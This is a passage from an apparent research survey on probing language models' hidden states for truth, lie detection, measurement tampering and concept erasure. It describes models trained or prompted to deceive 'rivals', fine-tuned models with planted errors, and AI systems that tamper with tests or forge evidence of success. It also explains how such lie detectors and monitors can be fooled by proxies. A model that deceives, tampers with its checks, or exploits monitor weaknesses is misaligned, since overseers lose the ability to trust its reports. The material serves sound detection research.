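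Bürger and colleagues found their two directions in several models and used them to build a lie detector. Though trained on simple statements, it detected lies in more realistic role-play scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for an ordinary logistic regression probe.

The balance between the two directions changes as a network processes a statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 to layer 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions. At layer 7, *t*_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and *t*_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, *t*_G accounted for more than *t*_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that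 the two-dimensional picture describes only a transitional stage in how the network represents truth.

This complicates comparisons between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones across six topics. The probes beat chance on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They may be right, but they tested each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they too chose layer 12, and a probe from a later layer might have beaten chance on more topics.

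A more general objection is that *t*_G might be a combination of other features. Suppose the network has no direction for T but has one for T × *f*, where *f* is +1 for English text and −1 for French. In a dataset of English statements, T and T × *f* are identical, and adding negations doesn't separate them because *f* stays at +1. The probe would look like a general truth probe until someone tried it on French, where it would label true statements false and false statements true. Bürger and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such combinations, since nobody can test every possible change of text. They point out that their direction also worked on new topics, new types of statement and the role-play scenarios, which makes it less likely that *t*_G depends on some feature that stayed constant in training. However, each of these tests covers only the features it varies.

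### Changing the prompt instead of the statement

A researcher can also keep a statement and rewrite the text around it, so that truth conflicts with what the context calls for. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labeled the true statements as lies, because those violate the user's expectation. A probe would have an AUROC near 0 if it tracked literal truth and near 1 if it tracked the expectation. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth, such as definitions and facts about the world, scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, so a suitable direction existed, but training on the narrower data had not found it.

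von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, carried out a much larger study of this kind. They wrote prompts for 15 "anti-factual" personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three language models answered 1,486 questions such as "Was the 1969 Moon landing staged on a film set?", once as a helpful assistant and once in persona, which makes 8,916 responses. The researchers kept only questions on which all three models answered correctly as the assistant and clearly contradicted the facts in persona. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted the model's *default belief*, meaning what it consistently says as the assistant, regardless of what the persona believes.

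At first, each response followed the prompt that had produced it, so every true answer came after the assistant prompt and every false one after a persona prompt. Most of the probes from earlier work did well on this data, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but a probe could have scored perfectly just by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt. The conspiracy theorist now says in one copy that the Moon landing was real and in the other that the government filmed it in Hollywood.

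Several probes then fell below chance, possibly because the true answer was now text that the model was unlikely to produce itself. Most probes did better when the researchers placed both answers under the assistant prompt, where the false answer was the unlikely one. One probe's score rose from 0.328 under the persona prompt to 0.991 under the assistant prompt.

Under the persona prompt, a true answer is both unlikely and disobedient. To find out which proxies the probes had picked up, von Klinski and colleagues built three further test sets, each of which opposes truth to one suspect:

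- For likelihood, the model sees 16 rounds of a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the previous answers are wrong. In the next round, the false answer is always more likely than the true one.
- For persona belief, the prompt introduces a character, such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The false answer is 13 and the true one is 42.
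- For instruction compliance, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets to a question such as "What is 7+6?". The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it. Other examples demand round brackets.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
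|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple facts and their negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| the model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| true statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| facts, negations and forced wrong answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

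All but one of the earlier probes scored far below chance on compliance, meaning they usually ranked an obedient falsehood above a disobedient truth. This is unsurprising for probes whose training data never separate truth from obedience, as in Jayabahu's ally trials, where the truth is also the prescribed answer. The exception scored 0.956, but it had scored 0.196 with the original prompts, so its ranking seems to have been reversed throughout.

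However, the same training examples can evidently lead to different proxies in different models, so whether a probe tracks compliance does not depend on the data alone. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 on Gemma 4 31B.

The new probe's training data also include questions with a forced wrong answer. For instance, the prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The probe learns to classify "Yes" as true and "No" as false, even though "No" follows the instruction and gets more than 99% of the probability the model assigns to the two answers. This training directly sets truth against likelihood and compliance, so the perfect scores on those two tests mainly show that the training worked. The score of 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is more informative,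 because the training data contained no anti-factual personas.

Von Klinski and colleagues also changed the design one step at a time, and their results show that the forced wrong answers account for only part of the improvement. An earlier probe, trained on facts and negations without a chat format and read at the end of the statement, scored 0.607 under the shared persona prompt. Reading at the marker that ends the model's turn raised the score to 0.898. Putting the training statements into a chat format left it at 0.885, and adding the forced wrong answers raised it to about 0.976. But on the compliance test, the score stayed below 0.17 after the first two changes and rose to 1.000 with the forced wrong answers.

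### The proxies that nobody tested

The same study shows that a probe can pass several tests and still fail another. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief, 0.990 on compliance, and 1.000 when each answer followed its original prompt. Under the shared persona prompt it scored 0.171, so it ranked the false answer above the true one about 83% of the time. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that more proxies probably remain to be found, and they expect that their own probe may fail on some of them too. Their probe averaged at least 0.900 on the persona tests in all three models, but under the shared prompt on Gemma 3 it scored only 0.693 when the persona was a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

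Rewritten inputs can test only the proxies that someone has thought of, and even those results need careful interpretation. In the compliance test, every true answer is disobedient and every false answer is obedient, so the test covers only two of the four combinations of truth and compliance. A probe can get a perfect AUROC and still depend a good deal on compliance, as in Klein's example of a score that mixes truth with a proxy. A probe with an AUROC near 0 may still respond to truth but give compliance more weight. Adding the other two combinations, "[13]" and "(11)", would let a researcher measure how much the score changes when only truth or only compliance changes.

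### What else an edit changes

Even a one-word edit can change several variables. Vicidomini compared sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", preferring these to negated pairs partly because "not" adds a word and shifts the position of everything after it. With the full stop, both sentences end in the same token, and the hidden state there can differ only because of what the network has computed. Without it, the last tokens are "star" and "planet", so the states also differ in which word they represent. Removing the full stop raised the average AUROC across six models from 0.500 to 0.534 at the input layer, before the network had computed anything. At later layers, it made truth look much more as if it lay along a single direction.

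Edits also tend to make text less familiar to the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered versions, so the probes did not have to generalize from one kind of text to another. On simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less probable to the model.

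A lower score after an edit may thus mean that the network handles unfamiliar text less well, rather than that the probe relied on a proxy. But unfamiliarity should push the AUROC towards 0.5, and the probes trained on affirmative statements fell almost to 0 on negated ones. A direction like *t*_P explains such a strong reversal much better, while a fall to 0.6 could have either cause.

Some edits change the truth of a statement about a fact the model hasn't learned. If a model hasn't learned a minor historical figure's mother tongue, replacing the right language with a wrong one may leave it equally uncertain. Vicidomini's small model could complete only 32% of a sample of prompts from CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts. The truth direction had an AUROC of 0.792 on that collection, compared with 0.938 on common facts that the model could reproduce. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026),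 in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they label neither true nor false. A two-category probe has to classify these as one or the other. Across 16 models, the researchers found that common probes did not provide a truth direction that transferred reliably, and that models did not represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

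### Readable after the answer

Rewriting the input can show what a model's answers depend on if the researcher records those answers. Most of the truth experiments described here instead record a probe's score, which measures what can be read from the hidden state, not what the model uses. For example, the new probe of von Klinski and colleagues reads the hidden state at the marker that ends the model's turn. The answer is already complete by then, so that state cannot have influenced it. The probe can show that a model's default belief is still readable after the model has answered as a flat-earther. Testing whether the model uses such a variable to choose its words requires intervening on the hidden state, which Marks and Tegmark also did along their truth directions.

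## Experiments in which the truth and the model's answer disagree

Researchers can also create conflict cases by training or instructing a model to give false answers in certain contexts. Because they know the true answer, they can check whether a probe's output matches the truth or the model's answer. Other conflict cases arise on their own, when a model makes a mistake and then judges it to be correct.

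### A secret bit for allies and rivals

In Jayabahu's game, where a model should report a secret bit truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals, the prompt states the bit, for example by saying that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the flag's value and supplies a code for the reply. If the code is K for 1 and L for 0, there are four possible trials:

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Letter to print |
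|---|---|---|---|
| ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| ally | 0 | 0 | L |
| rival | 1 | 0 | L |
| rival | 0 | 1 | K |

The code changes from trial to trial, so the letter carries almost no information about the prescribed answer. The probes read the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, just before the model chooses its letter. Unlike the state at the end of a finished answer, this state can still affect what the model prints.

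A probe trained only on ally trials, the *ally probe*, is both a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe. Its two AUROCs on rival trials must add up to 1 because of how the trials are labeled, whatever the network has learned. Suppose one rival trial has a true bit of 1 and another has a true bit of 0, so their prescribed answers are 0 and 1. If the probe gives the first trial a higher score, it ranks the pair correctly by truth and wrongly by prescribed answer. If it gives the second a higher score, the reverse holds, and a tie counts as half a success for each label. Every pair therefore adds exactly one success to the two counts combined.

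Jayabahu trained the language model Gemma-2-9B on the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. The model gained 1 point for a true answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. With a rival, it gained 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a true one. After training, the model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, the ally probe averaged a truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs.

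An AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A *mixed probe*, trained with truth labels on both ally and rival trials, scored 1.000 for the truth on the same hidden states in all three runs.

However, the mixed probe had the advantages of more training examples (700 rather than about 350) and of training on rival trials labelled with the truth. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. It does show that the true bit was still readable. A shortage of examples is a poor explanation for an AUROC of 0.006, since it would normally push the score towards 0.5.

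The mixed probe is also not just the ally probe with its sign reversed. In four models trained on the game, the two probes' directions at the last layer were 54 to 58 degrees apart, not the 180 degrees that a reversed sign would give.

Training a probe on ally trials doesn't determine how it behaves on rival trials, so it need not follow the prescribed answer there. In the trained Gemma model, ally probes from earlier layers ranked rival trials perfectly by truth. In one run, the score then fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 at layer 27. Two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each learned to give every rival the same value. Because the bit was random, that value was false about half the time, which made the models seem to deceive rivals at that rate. Their ally probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth at the last layer.

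In an early comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the ally probe scored 0.000 after reward training but at least 0.985 when the same base model only had instructions to deceive. This difference may have come from how reliably the two models played the game, rather than from whether deception was rewarded or requested. The instructed model was less reliable, answering falsely on only 73.5% of rival trials and truthfully on 90.2% of ally trials. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs from other model families in which both versions played perfectly, and every probe scored 0.000.

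### Fitting a new probe or freezing an old one

A researcher comparing hidden states under different prompts can either *refit* the probe, training a new one for each prompt, or *freeze* it, training one and using the same weights for every prompt. When a refitted probe's score changes, the cause may be the hidden states or the probe's new weights. Freezing the probe rules out the weights as a cause.

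Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions about rivals, without changing the model's weights. The mildest told the model to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and the strictest required a lie every time. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and applied it, frozen, to the other 14. Its truth AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while those of probes refitted on each wording's ally trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

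Under one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so more testing on allies would not have revealed the difference. The model's behaviour did not predict the refitted probe's score either. Under two of the wordings, the model answered rivals falsely almost equally often (80.3% and 80.5% of the time), yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

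A frozen probe can do worse than a refitted one. Jayabahu also froze a mixed probe trained on prompts that stated the bit and applied it to prompts from which the model had to infer the bit. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted mixed probe reached 1.000 by layer 24. The frozen score shows whether a variable is still readable along the old direction. Reporting the refitted score as well lets a researcher tell whether the information has been lost under the new conditions or is readable along a different direction.

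### Inferring the bit and steering the answer

In the main experiments, the prompt states the bit's value, so a probe that finds the bit may only be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In a second version, the model has to work out the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and an overflow bit is set to 1 if P holds fewer items than Q and to 0 otherwise. The bit is therefore 0, but swapping the quantities or replacing "fewer" with "more" would change it to 1.

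Neither the order of the quantities nor the wording of the rule determines the bit by itself, and no weighted sum of those two features classifies all four combinations correctly. At layers 8 and 16 of an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, probes read each feature perfectly, but a mixed probe for the bit scored only 0.442 and 0.530. Mixed probes for the bit reached 1.000 in the later layers, compared with layer 4 or earlier when the prompt stated the bit. This delay is good evidence that the probe was not just reading a copied token. A mixed probe trained on two of the four prompt templates also worked on the other two, with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

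But this model did not play the game well. In one run it answered falsely on 54.5% of rival trials and correctly on 73.3% of ally trials. Three attempts to train a model on the inferred bit by reinforcement learning also failed. So nobody has yet combined a reliably deceptive model, an inferred bit and an ally probe that scores near zero.

Jayabahu also tested whether the probes' directions affect the answer by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs. Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma model along the mixed probe's direction at layer 32, with additions as large as 1.35 times the typical length of the hidden state. At most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. Steering along the ally probe's direction at comparable strengths changed answers, although that probe was far worse at detecting the truth.

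The instructed Gemma model showed the same contrast. On rival trials where the true bit was 1, steering moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% along the mixed probe's direction, and between 16% and 93% along the ally probe's direction.

Despite these results, the model must use information about the secret bit, because it could not otherwise reliably give rivals the opposite of a random bit. It may use that information in an earlier layer or along other directions. The results also do not show that the ally probe's direction represents the truth. Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial, and a vector that simply favours the answer "1" would make answers more truthful when the bit is 1 and less truthful when it is 0. In a trained Qwen2.5-14B, adding the mixed probe's direction did make as many as 57% of answers truthful when the bit was 1, but only when the added vector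 was more than twice as long as a typical hidden state.

Removing the mixed probe's direction was inconclusive. The trained Gemma model behaved as before, but a new probe could still decode the bit perfectly from what remained.

### Models with a planted error

In an earlier, less tidy experiment, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a probe trained on truthful contexts could be learning either the correct answer or what the model will output. They were working on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of reading the truth from a network's hidden states when its output is unreliable.

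*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes 96 "quirky" models, made by fine-tuning eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-no questions. The models are trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contains the name Bob. For example, when the prompt contains Bob, an addition model should accept 23 + 45 = 78, where the first digit is one too high, and reject 68. A geography model should accept a city as a regional capital for Bob if it is the region's largest city.

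Unlike the bits in the rival trials, Bob's answers are sometimes right, because the largest city is sometimes the capital. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested probes on the questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ. In Bob's contexts, a probe trained in Alice's contexts would have an AUROC near 1 if it tracked the truth and near 0 if it tracked Bob's answers. Probes from the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those from later layers sometimes tracked the model's output, much like Jayabahu's ally probes.

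The researchers measured how much of the gap between two truth AUROCs each probe closed. The lower AUROC came from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the higher from a probe trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. The best method closed 89% of the gap on average. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method then scored 0.79, which closed about 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87.

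A probe trained with truth labels in Bob's contexts scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's. The fine-tuning evidently changed the models' answers without making the truth much harder to read. This probe plays the same role as Jayabahu's mixed probe and also requires labelled conflict cases.

The other probes' good scores also depended on the choice of layer. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, judged only on the contexts it was trained in. This rule needs no labels from Bob's contexts, but they adopted it partly because the middle layers had generalised better than the later ones, and they needed those labels to find that out.

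Contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' method that looks for logical consistency, rarely followed Bob's answers. But it was less accurate overall, closing 54% of the gap in the harder test. When the researchers trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, it closed only 15%, so its ability to learn without labels was no advantage here.

Mallen and colleagues also reflected the hidden states. If a state lay 3 units above the average along a probe's direction, they moved it to 3 units below and left everything else unchanged. Reflecting along the direction that joins the average states for true and false examples affected the answers far more than reflecting along a direction from logistic regression. The effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where probes based on the average states generalised best. Jayabahu's mixed probe also had a weak steering effect, but Mallen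 and colleagues suggest that their intervention may simply have disrupted the later layers.

Mallen and colleagues also used the hidden states to flag unusual processing, without trying to recover the right answer. They collected probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, modelled their usual pattern, and measured how far each new example departed from it. With the best probes, the average AUROC for distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's was 0.95. The name "Bob" changes the hidden states, so the detector may have responded partly to the name. But the detector did worse on the three datasets where the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob, so the name is probably not the whole explanation.

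The design separates the truth from the fine-tuned model's output, but not from the answers the model would have given before fine-tuning. A probe that tracks the original model's answers could pass the test, because those answers match the truth wherever that model was right.

Researchers still use the quirky models. *MechELK* (2026) includes them among its three benchmarks for eliciting latent knowledge. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites them as evidence that probes can recover correct answers when a model's output is wrong. However, it trains an alternate persona inside the model, rather than an external probe, to report the model's latent knowledge.

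### Sensors that report an outcome that did not happen

A model rewarded for passing software tests may alter the tests instead of fixing the software. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets for studying this kind of tampering. In these datasets, the fact is whether the desired outcome occurred, and the proxy is whether every measurement indicates that it did.

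In one dataset, each example is a short computer program that begins with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few commands, and three measurements check the vault for a diamond's shine, a diamond's hardness and the word "Diamond" in its printed contents. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that it always reports the right shine and prints "Diamond". Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*, because all three measurements are positive but the diamond is gone, and use *real positive* for cases where all three are positive and the diamond is there.

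Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The vault data include 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake positives. A detection method is given the measurements but not the truth, so its training data contain conflict cases that are not labeled as such. Its score is its AUROC for distinguishing real positives from fake ones. A method that detects only whether all the measurements are positive scores 0.5, because they are all positive in both cases.

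The researchers first trained language models to predict the measurements, then trained probes on the resulting hidden states. One method used examples where the measurements disagree. If the vault has the right shine but the wrong hardness, someone may have tampered unsuccessfully, and the mismatch is detectable without truth labels. A probe that learns to recognise such cases may also recognise successful tampering.

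This method did best on a dataset of stories in which an AI system must reach a profit target and sometimes forges evidence of having reached it. On the same stories, probes trained to predict the measurements on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault data.

No method helped much on the fourth dataset, where the task is to judge whether a computer function is correct. One fake positive is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The models had trouble predicting even the test results, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests, so the poor scores are weak evidence about whether the detection methods could work with a more capable model.

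In all four datasets, the researchers arranged the tampering, and no model had learned to tamper to earn a reward. Later work still uses a trusted set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests whether a new output depends on the same weights as the trusted examples by estimating how strongly the examples influence each other through those weights.

### When a model endorses its own mistake

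Models also make mistakes that nobody planted, and often judge their wrong answers to be correct. A probe trained to predict whether an answer is correct might therefore be detecting the model's own opinion of it. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this by asking models, after each answer, whether they believed it was correct. Lu kept only answers for which the probability of "Yes" was at least 70% or at most 30%, and sorted them into four cells:

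| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

For example, if a model outputs 197 for 14 × 14 and then gives "Yes" a probability of 86% when asked whether that answer is correct, the answer belongs in cell C. The truth and the model's judgement conflict in cells B and C. A probe for correctness should rank B above C, and a probe for self-judgement should rank C above B.

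Lu took the hidden state at the last token of each answer, before the model saw the question about its correctness. If A, B, C and D now stand for the average states in the four cells, the usual contrast between correct and wrong answers is A − D when the model judges all its answers correctly. Lu split this into two directions:

- self-judgement = ((A − B) + (C − D)) / 2
- correctness = ((A − C) + (B − D)) / 2

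The first difference compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the second compares correct with wrong answers while holding the judgement fixed. Their sum is A − D, so a probe trained only on A and D combines the two. Bürger and colleagues used the same arithmetic to separate truth from the effect of "not".

Lu calculated both directions from maths problems, froze them and tested them on questions about which actor played a part in a film, then did the reverse. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters gave eight tests. On the conflict cases, the self-judgement direction had AUROCs between 0.572 and 0.928 for self-judgement, always above the chance level of 0.5. The correctness direction had AUROCs between 0.167 and 0.441 for correctness, always below chance. Correctness and self-judgement are opposite labels on these cases, as truth and the prescribed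 answer are on rival trials, so an AUROC of 0.167 for correctness is an AUROC of 0.833 for self-judgement.

A direction based only on correctness labels also ranked endorsed mistakes above rejected correct answers in all eight tests, so the way Lu split the contrast is less likely to explain the result. The change of subject was not the only cause either, because even on new questions from the same subject, the correctness direction beat chance in just one of eight tests (Llama-3.1-8B on maths, with an AUROC of 0.693).

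Despite these low scores, the correctness direction does contain some information about correctness. Lu also compared answers to the same question across all four cells. For Llama's maths direction on film questions, going from a wrong answer to a correct one raised the standardised score by about 0.42 on average, while going from a rejected answer to an endorsed one raised it by about 1.11. An endorsed mistake therefore outscored a rejected correct answer by about 0.69. In all eight tests, the effect of correctness was positive but smaller than that of self-judgement. With B and C alone, nobody could have distinguished this mixture from a direction that ignores correctness.

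The pattern also appeared on two multiple-choice benchmarks that were not used to calculate the directions. It remained after corrections for answer length and the probability the model gave the answer, except in one of the 16 multiple-choice tests. Lu concludes that a probe can transfer well between subjects without measuring correctness. The evidence supports this well for these simple directions, but a more flexible probe, or one trained for a single task, might do better.

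The results also do not show how often correctness and self-judgement conflict in ordinary use, because Lu filtered the sample. For each question, Lu generated eight answers, picked one correct and one wrong answer if there were any of each, and kept the pair only if the model judged both confidently.

Lu also did not intervene to set either variable. A model's judgement may be correlated with other things, such as how familiar an answer is or how committed the model is to it, and the direction could reflect any of these. Whether the model uses either direction to choose or judge an answer is untested.

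How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. A probe meant to detect factual errors fails if it tracks self-judgement, because it will miss the errors that the model judges to be correct. A lie detector may have a different target. Von Klinski and colleagues, for instance, defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant, and self-judgement may be closer to that than correctness is.

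### Which proxy each design excludes, and at what cost

The four designs oppose the truth to different variables and need labelled conflict cases for different purposes.

| Design | What conflicts with the truth | Source of the conflict cases | Use of their truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ally and rival game | the prescribed answer | the rules of the game | training and testing the mixed probe |
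| quirky models | the fine-tuned model's output | a planted error | testing the probe |
| measurement tampering | positive measurements | tampering arranged by researchers | testing the detector |
| self-judgement | the model's opinion of its answer | the model's own mistakes | calculating and testing the directions |

Ruling out one proxy does little to rule out the others. The mixed probe's perfect score on rival trials shows that it isn't reading the prescribed answer, but it could still be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. A good score on quirky models rules out Bob's answers, but those models never have to judge their own mistakes. None of the designs varies every proxy at once. Compliance and likelihood, which misled the probes in the previous section, would need separate tests.

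Labelled conflict cases are hard to obtain outside such experiments, because someone must know the truth and have examples in which the model's answer contradicts it. A company monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no such examples. Jayabahu acknowledges this and offers no way to identify a truth probe without them.

Conflict cases can be rare. Some lie detectors learn to distinguish honest from dishonest instructions, on the assumption that the model lies when told to. Labels for whether the model was told to lie and whether it lied differ only when the model disobeys. If the two labels agree on a share *p* of trials, collecting about 25 disagreements takes 25 / (1 − *p*) trials, which is 100 trials at 75% agreement, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. In one of Jayabahu's tests, Qwen2.5-14B obeyed the dishonest instruction on all 1,490 trials, so the test produced no conflict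 cases.

Collecting natural mistakes also takes a lot of work. In Lu's study, OLMo-3-7B answered 5,549 maths problems eight times each, giving more than 44,000 answers, and the selection procedure left 325 conflict cases. Those problems had known solutions, whereas for questions that people cannot answer, someone would first have to find the truth some other way.

Planting an error makes it easy to create cases where the truth and the model's answer disagree, but it also determines how the model goes wrong. The quirky models reliably answer truthfully in some contexts, and a single name switches them to the error. Mallen and colleagues point out that a real model might never track the truth, and might instead rely on something that matches the truth on every question people can check. Its correct answers would then be no evidence that it was tracking the truth, and a probe trained on them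 could learn to detect whatever the model relies on instead.

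## Removing one variable from the hidden state

*Erasure* is one way to test whether a network uses a variable that probes can read. A researcher changes the hidden states so that probes can no longer read the variable, lets the network finish its computation, and checks whether the answers change. If they stay the same, the network did not need whatever the researcher removed.

### What an unchanged answer means

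The simplest kind of erasure takes a probe with weights *w* and removes the part of the hidden state *x* that lies along them:

*x*′ = *x* − ((*w* · *x*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

Here *w* · *x* is the probe's score, the weighted sum of the state's entries. The new state always scores zero, so this probe now gives the same output for every input.

The two-number network from earlier has the hidden state (3T, P) and answers "yes" when the sum is positive. A probe with weights (0, 1) reads P, and projecting out its direction turns (3, 1) into (3, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads T, and projecting out its direction turns the same state into (0, 1). The table shows the output in each case.

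| Statement | Intact | P removed | T removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, widely believed | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| false, widely disbelieved | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| true, widely disbelieved | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| false, widely believed | −2 | −3 | 1 |

Removing P changes no answers, as expected of a network that follows the rule "answer T". Removing T reverses both answers in the conflict cases (the last two rows) but changes neither answer in the first two rows, where P is enough to produce the right answer. The quiz contains only the first two rows, so a researcher with only quiz questions would find that the network needs neither variable, although it follows T whenever the two disagree. An unchanged answer therefore shows only that the network could do without a variable on the inputs tested, not that it does not use it.

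### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

Removing one direction from a real hidden state is often not enough, because a new probe can find the same variable along another direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear probe, projects out its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats guessing. For a yes-or-no variable, each round removes one dimension.

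INLP has been tested on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network could still separate the two groups with 85.0% accuracy. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might still use a variable that linear erasure has hidden from every linear probe.

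Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out what the language model BERT needs to predict words. They erased a grammatical property from BERT's final hidden states and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Two controls helped them interpret any drop in accuracy. The first removed the same number of random directions, since almost any large change to a hidden state does some damage. The second gave back the erased property as a separate input and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy did not recover, the erasure must have removed something else as well.

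Before any erasure, BERT's accuracy was about 94%. It was that high because the model could see the word it had to predict.

| Property erased | Dimensions removed | Accuracy after erasure | After random removal | With the property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
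| grammatical relation (41 classes) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, and erasing them at the last layer cannot detect that use.

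The part-of-speech result is good evidence that BERT needs part-of-speech information, because random removal did far less damage. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. Erasing them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal.

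### Erasing a variable in one step

INLP removes so many dimensions partly because it looks for directions one probe at a time. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that removing a single direction, the difference between the average states of the two classes, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the relations between other words less.

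Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average state. This holds for every convex loss, including those usually used to train probes. A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average state. If all classes have the same average state, the probe therefore gives them the same average score, and under a convex loss it can do no better than always guessing that score.

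Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the hidden states the least, measured by mean squared distance, among all transformations that multiply the state by a matrix and add a constant:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺ *Q* *W* (*x* − *μ*)

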